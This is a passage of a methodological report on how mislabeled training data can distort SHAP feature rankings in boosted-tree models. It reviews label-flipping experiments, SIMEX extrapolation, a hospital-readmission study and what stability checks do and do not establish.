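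The researchers measured performance and fairness, not SHAP values, but the error formula suggests how the SHAP values of a feature such as poverty would change. Suppose 50% of poor people and 40% of others have hypertension. If 30% of the cases among poor people go unrecorded, their recorded rate is 35%. Poverty would then appear to lower the risk by 5 percentage points instead of raising it by 10. Its SHAP importance would halve and its SHAP values would change sign.

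An accuracy check might detect little of the effect of altered labels. In an unemployment dataset, Jackson and colleagues flipped labels only for people who met two conditions, one based on race and the other on migration. CatBoost's accuracy changed by 0.12%, but some measures of unfairness toward minority groups rose by up to 700%. The model's predictions for these groups had clearly changed, and its SHAP values probably had too.

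### How well wrong labels can be found

If an analyst could find and correct the wrong labels, the ranking might recover. After flipping 40% of the labels in the detection test described earlier, Brophy and colleagues corrected any flips among the 5% to 30% of rows that looked most suspicious. Even a perfect method could have found only three quarters of the errors by checking 30% of the rows. The task was easier than usual in one way, because a row checked at random had a 40% chance of having a wrong label, compared with 5% in a dataset with 5% noise.

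Neither Brophy and colleagues nor Eisenbürger and colleagues checked whether correcting the labels restored the original feature ranking. Correcting only the easiest errors might not restore it. Most detection methods flag rows whose labels contradict a confident prediction, so errors are harder to find in rows with a predicted probability near 50%. If the original errors were random, those that remain after cleaning will tend to be concentrated in these rows. As shown earlier, errors with this pattern can reorder features even on the probability scale. A method can also flag correct labels that the model didn't expect. Changing those labels makes the outcome look more predictable than it is and exaggerates the importance of features the model already relies on.

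### Noise in the features is a different test

Many studies of SHAP's robustness add noise to the features and leave the outcomes unchanged, so their noise levels don't measure label errors. For example, Văduva and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to the rows being explained in a dataset of telephone customers. As the noise rose from 1% to 10%, the average stability score fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for XGBoost and from 0.98 to 0.92 for random forests. They infer that XGBoost explanations need additional verification when business data contains 5% noise or more.

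That 5% refers to small shifts in feature values, not to the share of labels that are wrong. A model trained on badly mislabeled data could still score very well if its predictions varied smoothly with the features.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports an experiment that flipped each label with a probability of 20% and applied SHAP to the resulting model. But the model was a neural network that classified photographs, and the SHAP values belonged to individual pixels. The same pixel can show different things in different photographs, so a global ranking of pixels would not be comparable to a ranking of columns in a table.

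### The experiments compared

| Study | Model | What changed | Importance measure | Levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues | XGBoost | Random noise in a numerical outcome, with new rows each time | SHAP | Standard deviation of 1 or 2 | Same average order, but the weakest relevant feature almost tied with irrelevant ones |
| Zhu and colleagues | Random forest | Strength of the link between one feature and newly generated labels | SHAP | Several strengths | Irrelevant features with many distinct values gained importance |
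| Ayad and colleagues | Decision tree | Labels inverted at random | SHAP | 0%, 25%, 50% | Importance of both features fell; no count of reversals |
| Ayad and colleagues | Decision tree, random forest | Labels inverted at random | Built-in | 0%, 25%, 50% | Relevant feature stayed first at 25% unless the two features were perfectly correlated; order unreliable at 50% |
| Kranas and colleagues | Random forest | Equal numbers of positives and negatives flipped | Built-in, permutation | 0% to 20% | Same top feature, except for permutation importance at 10% |
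| Kranas and colleagues | Gradient boosting | Equal numbers of positives and negatives flipped | None | 0% to 20% | AUC of 0.673 at 20%, measured on partly wrong test labels |
| Pau and colleagues | Seven feature-selection methods | Equal numbers of positives and negatives flipped | Each method's own score | 10% and 20% of positives | Correlation among the most stable; support vector machines below 0.4 on gene data |
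| Jackson and colleagues | CatBoost, XGBoost and 20 others | Labels flipped at random or within a subgroup | None | Up to 50% at random; about 7% overall for subgroups | Boosted trees' accuracy robust to random flips, less so to subgroup errors |
| Văduva and colleagues | XGBoost and three others | Features of the explained rows, with labels unchanged | SHAP | 1% to 10% | XGBoost's stability score fell from 0.89 to 0.79 |

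## What a stable ranking says about a model's reliability

Suppose an analyst flips 5% of the training labels at random, retrains the model, repeats this 50 times and finds the same four features near the top in almost every run. The analyst can reasonably conclude that their high rank doesn't depend on a few particular labels, as long as any errors in the original labels are random and no more common than the flips. Training the model only once wouldn't show this, because the top feature might lose its place if two labels changed.

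The conclusion holds only for the top features and for the kind and amount of label noise tested. It doesn't cover a 20% error rate or errors concentrated in one group of patients. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the labels are right, that the model predicts well, or that its top features cause the outcome, although people easily assume it does.

### A stable ranking can come from wrong labels

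In the earlier clinic-visit example, the recorded disease rates are 18% for frequent visitors and 10% for the rest, although the true rates are equal. This false gap of 8 percentage points puts visit frequency above a real risk factor, whose recorded gap is 5.6 points. Flipping another 10% of the labels at random changes the recorded rates to 24.4% and 18%, so the false gap shrinks to 6.4 points. The real risk factor's gap shrinks to 4.5 points. Visit frequency still ranks above the real risk factor, so the wrong ranking passes the stability check.

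Random flips shrink both gaps by the same proportion, so with enough data, no flip rate below 50% would change the order of these two features on the probability scale.

The check also adds errors to those already in the labels, which moves the data further from the truth. Random label errors at rate e shrink SHAP values on the probability scale by a factor of 1−2e. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the analyst flips 10% of all labels at random, the total error rate rises to 18% and the factor falls from 0.8 to 0.64. With correct labels, the factor would be 1.

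On the log-odds scale, the ranking may already have reversed before the check begins. In the earlier example with two groups, random errors reverse the order of features A and B at a rate of about 9%. If the recorded labels contain 10% errors, a model with unlimited data would give these importances:

| Labels | Total error rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Recorded | 10% | 0.190 | 0.199 |
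| Another 10% flipped | 18% | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Another 18% flipped | 24.4% | 0.075 | 0.126 |

The analyst sees only the last three rows, where B always leads and its relative lead grows with the noise. With a real dataset, retraining on the recorded labels would probably show that A and B are nearly tied, but nothing would suggest that A should be far ahead.

If an explanation hardly changes when a label changes, it is also weak evidence that the label was right. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on bird and dog photographs after flipping 10% of the labels. They compared its explanations for individual training photographs with those of a network trained with the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tested, on an index where 1 means visually identical. Someone looking at the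 explanations would have had little chance of spotting the mislabeled photographs.

The researchers also asked 54 people whether they would recommend various image classifiers for sale. Participants rejected the one trained on wrong labels, mostly because of its predictions rather than its explanations. The explanations were better at exposing a different fault, highlighting the background when every bird in the training photographs appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo. These explanations were heat maps of single photographs, so the similarity scores don't carry over to rankings of table columns.

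### Extrapolating back to correct labels

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) is a statistical method that uses added noise to estimate what a result would be without noise. One version deals with misclassified categories such as 0/1 labels. The analyst adds errors in steps, records how the estimate changes, fits a curve to the results and extends the curve back to the point where there would be no errors.

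If the recorded labels have symmetric errors at a known rate e, the analyst flips labels at step t with a probability a, chosen so that

$$1-2a = (1-2e)^t$$

The total shrinkage factor is then (1−2e)^(1+t). The recorded labels correspond to t = 0 and correct labels to t = −1. At each step, the analyst retrains the model many times and averages each feature's importance.

The last three rows of the table above are steps 0, 1 and 2. A quadratic curve through them gives an importance of 0.31 for A and 0.25 for B at t = −1. This puts A and B in the correct order, and the estimate for B is almost exact, but A's true importance is more than three times its estimate. Most of A's decline happens between 0% and 10% errors, and there is little sign of it in the later points.

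The method also depends on knowing the pattern of the errors. Suppose the analyst of the clinic records wrongly assumes 10% symmetric errors. The false gap for visit frequency falls from 8 points to 6.4 and then 5.1 as the noise increases, so extrapolating the curve backward gives about 9.9 points, which is further from the true value of zero. An analyst who knew that the records miss 10% of cases among frequent visitors and 50% among the rest could remove recorded cases at those rates in each step. The gap would then rise from 8 points to 11.2 and then 12.1, and extrapolating backward would give about 2.5, much closer to zero. But an analyst who knew the error rates that precisely would already suspect visit frequency.

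SIMEX also assumes that the estimate changes smoothly with the noise, but in boosted trees a changed split can suddenly shift importance from one feature to another. Averaging over many runs should smooth out most of these jumps. Irrelevant features are harder to handle because their importance comes from chance variation, and there is no reason to expect it to follow the same kind of curve.

No published work appears to have applied SIMEX to the SHAP rankings of boosted trees.

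### A stable ranking from a weak model

Ahmed.K and Syed Masood (2026), in *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk*, trained XGBoost on records from 130 US hospitals to predict whether patients with diabetes would be readmitted within 30 days. The five features with the largest SHAP importance were present in 98.3% of bootstrap runs. They conclude from this and other robustness checks that the model's performance and feature importances were "driven by the structure in data and not by sampling noise".

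The result is evidence against sampling noise, although it is unclear from the paper's description of the test whether each run retrained the model. But "structure in data" can include patterns that have nothing to do with a patient's health. In the paper's SHAP ranking, the top two features were the number of prior inpatient visits and discharge status, followed by Encounter ID and Patient Identifier, which are record numbers.

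A record number could help a model predict readmission in a few ways. If the numbers were assigned in order, a low one would indicate an early admission, and readmission rates may have changed over the years. A patient identifier could also help the trees recognize people with several admissions. The researchers describe dividing the data by hospital encounter, so the same patient could appear in both the training and the test rows, which would make the model look better than it is. None of this would make the ranking unstable, because every bootstrap sample contains the same kind of numbers.

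#### Accuracy

The model's AUC on the test rows was 0.686, within the usual range for this task. Of the patients it flagged as high-risk, 18% were readmitted, compared with about 11% of all patients. With so many records, trees can repeatedly find the same weak relationships, so the leading features can be very stable even if they don't predict the outcome well.

#### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. Ahmed.K and Syed Masood describe their model's calibration as generally good, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. Only 18% of the patients with a predicted risk of at least 50%, the threshold for flagging, were readmitted. This is probably because the researchers gave positives a weight of 7.96 to compensate for their rarity. That weight multiplies the predicted odds by about 8, which turns a true risk of 11% into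 a predicted risk of about 50%. The calibration results would make sense if they refer to rescaled predictions.

In an ideal model, the weight adds 2.07 to every prediction on the log-odds scale. This raises the baseline but leaves the SHAP values unchanged, so a ranking can be stable and correct while every predicted risk is far too high.

#### New populations

The records date from 1999 to 2008, and the researchers list the lack of external validation as a limitation. They also report some overfitting and therefore advise caution in interpreting the SHAP results. Performance on the validation rows stopped improving after about 50 rounds, while performance on the training rows kept rising until training stopped. The record numbers are another reason for doubt, since a different hospital would number its patients differently.

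Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, propose assessing stability and transportability separately. Bootstrapping can measure stability, but testing whether a model works elsewhere requires data from other hospitals. They also propose separate checks of whether explanations match the model and whether those explanations improve doctors' decisions.

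#### Causes

A feature can rank high without causing readmissions. This is obvious for an encounter number but easier to miss for prior inpatient visits, which probably rank first because sicker patients have more of them. Turning a patient away today would lower next year's count without making the patient any healthier.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that this gap remains even if a model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly, because the model may still work differently from the phenomenon. For example, a model might predict storms from a barometer reading. SHAP would correctly credit the barometer, but moving its needle by hand wouldn't change the weather. Retraining the model wouldn't close the gap, since every new version would also rely on the barometer.

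### How often SHAP recovers the real relationships

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested how well explanations match the relationships that generated the data. They first reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that used SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, researchers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the real world; in leading journals, the share was 16%.

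The researchers then simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows, varying the number of features, the correlations between them and the complexity of their effects. For each dataset, they searched several types of model, including XGBoost, and kept the most accurate one. They used Spearman's correlation to compare its SHAP ranking with the ranking from applying SHAP to the true formula. They also changed one feature at a time and checked whether its SHAP value moved in the same direction as the true outcome.

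SHAP did well on average in both tests, but in the worst cases the correlation between the two rankings fell to about 0.5. Better accuracy helped but didn't guarantee a close match. For each dataset, the researchers also compared the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and 11th in another. Wang and colleagues identify correlated features as the main cause of mismatches with the true relationships.

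In their results, the SHAP rankings tended to be closer to the truth in datasets where the ten models had similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.79. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging how close the rankings were to the truth, with a correlation of 0.09. An analyst who finds that several accurate models rank the features the same way therefore has some reason to trust the ranking.

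But this reasoning assumes that no group of rows has systematically wrong labels. That was true here because the researchers generated their outcomes from the true formula with a fixed amount of noise. With labels like those in the clinic records, all ten models would probably have agreed on a wrong ranking. The correlation with correct effect directions was also much lower, at 0.33.

No one appears to have published an independent replication. Wang and colleagues compared different models trained on the same labels, so it is unknown whether agreement between models trained on flipped labels would predict a correct ranking equally well.

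Agreement between different SHAP methods is less informative than agreement between models, because the methods all divide credit by the same rule. Ayad and colleagues found that several SHAP methods gave very similar results for decision trees but matched the study's "true" importances less closely than the other methods compared. The size of the mismatch is uncertain because the study made errors in calculating those importances for noisy labels.

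A consistently low rank doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. In the simulation by Xiang and colleagues, one of the ten true signals ranked only 85th of 1,000 features, even when the ranking combined 1,000 resamples.

Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study of restaurant survival in which researchers used SHAP to select promising features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

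### What a changed ranking means

A ranking can change after an analyst flips some labels even if the model is reliable, because correlated features often swap places when a model is retrained on the same labels. For the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues calculate that two retrained XGBoost models would order about 27 of the 435 feature pairs differently. They point out that several published studies nevertheless rank these features in a definite order based on a single model.

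An analyst can check whether a swap matters by comparing the predictions and the correlated features' combined importance before and after retraining. Suppose a tumor's perimeter has an importance of 10 points and its area 2, and after retraining they have 3 and 9. Their combined importance is still 12 points, so if hardly any patient's predicted risk has changed, the swap makes little difference to anyone who uses the predictions. It does matter to a researcher who wants to know which measurement is biologically important, but the original ranking couldn't have answered that question either.

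A change in the ranking is more serious if the predictions also change, especially for one group of patients. The analyst should then check how realistic the label flips were, especially if the disease is rare, and whether the ranking also changed on the probability scale.

A ranking that stays the same after the labels are completely shuffled would be a warning sign, because shuffling removes any real relationship between the features and the labels. One possible cause is a feature that contains the label, such as the average outcome in each patient's postcode, when some postcodes have only two or three patients. If the averages are recomputed after shuffling, each one still includes the patient's own label and helps predict it, so the feature can rank at the top in every run. A script that reloads the original labels by mistake would also produce a ranking that appears stable.

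The table lists conclusions that people might draw from an altered-label check and the evidence each would need:

| Conclusion | Does the check support it? | Better or further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The top features don't depend on a few labels | Yes, if the ranking is stable, for the kind and amount of noise tested | Flips that imitate likely errors, or a search for the most influential labels |
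| The recorded labels are right | No | Expert review of a random sample of rows |
| Correct labels would give the same ranking | Only if existing errors are rare and resemble the flips tested | Retraining on corrected labels |
| The model predicts accurately | No | Test rows with checked labels |
| The predicted risks are right | No | Comparison of predicted risks with observed frequencies |
| The top features cause the outcome | No | An experiment, or a study designed to estimate causal effects |
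| The model will work elsewhere | No | Data from other places and later years |
| Low-ranked features are irrelevant | No | Tests of each feature, and of correlated features as a group, on new data |
| A changed ranking means the model is unreliable | Not by itself | Comparison of predictions and of the combined importance of correlated features |
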